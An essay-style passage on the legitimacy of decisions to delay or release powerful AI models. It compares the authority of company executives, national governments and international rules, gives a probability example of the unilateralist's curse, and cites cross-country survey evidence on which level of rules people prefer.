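The case against delays imposed by companies is that nobody elected their executives. A few people decide when hospitals, schools and rival businesses get a powerful tool, and those who lose out can't vote on the decision or appeal it. The executives also own shares in the companies they are supposed to restrain. On this view, even a wise delay lacks authority, just as a private citizen has no right to close a road because it looks dangerous.

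But releasing a model is also a unilateral choice. Customers agree to use it, while people whose networks are attacked with its help never agreed to that risk. By ordinary standards, releasing a risky model needs more justification than withholding it, because a company normally has the right not to sell a product but has no general right to expose strangers to danger.

One company's release can expose everyone to a dangerous model, even if every other company delays. If five developers have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases its model. The most optimistic developer then decides for the whole world, which few people would consider a fair procedure.

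The argument for a company's right to withhold a model is weaker if the company keeps using it. The company gains research and power from the model, while customers get nothing and outsiders still bear the risk of its theft or escape. In a complete delay, the developer at least goes without the model too. Internal-only use therefore needs outside approval more than a complete delay does, though it attracts much less public attention.

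A government has a better claim to decide than a company because voters can replace it and courts can overrule it. That claim doesn't extend to people in other countries. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, people around the world lost access, and most of them had no part in electing that government. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries with the most power over frontier AI.
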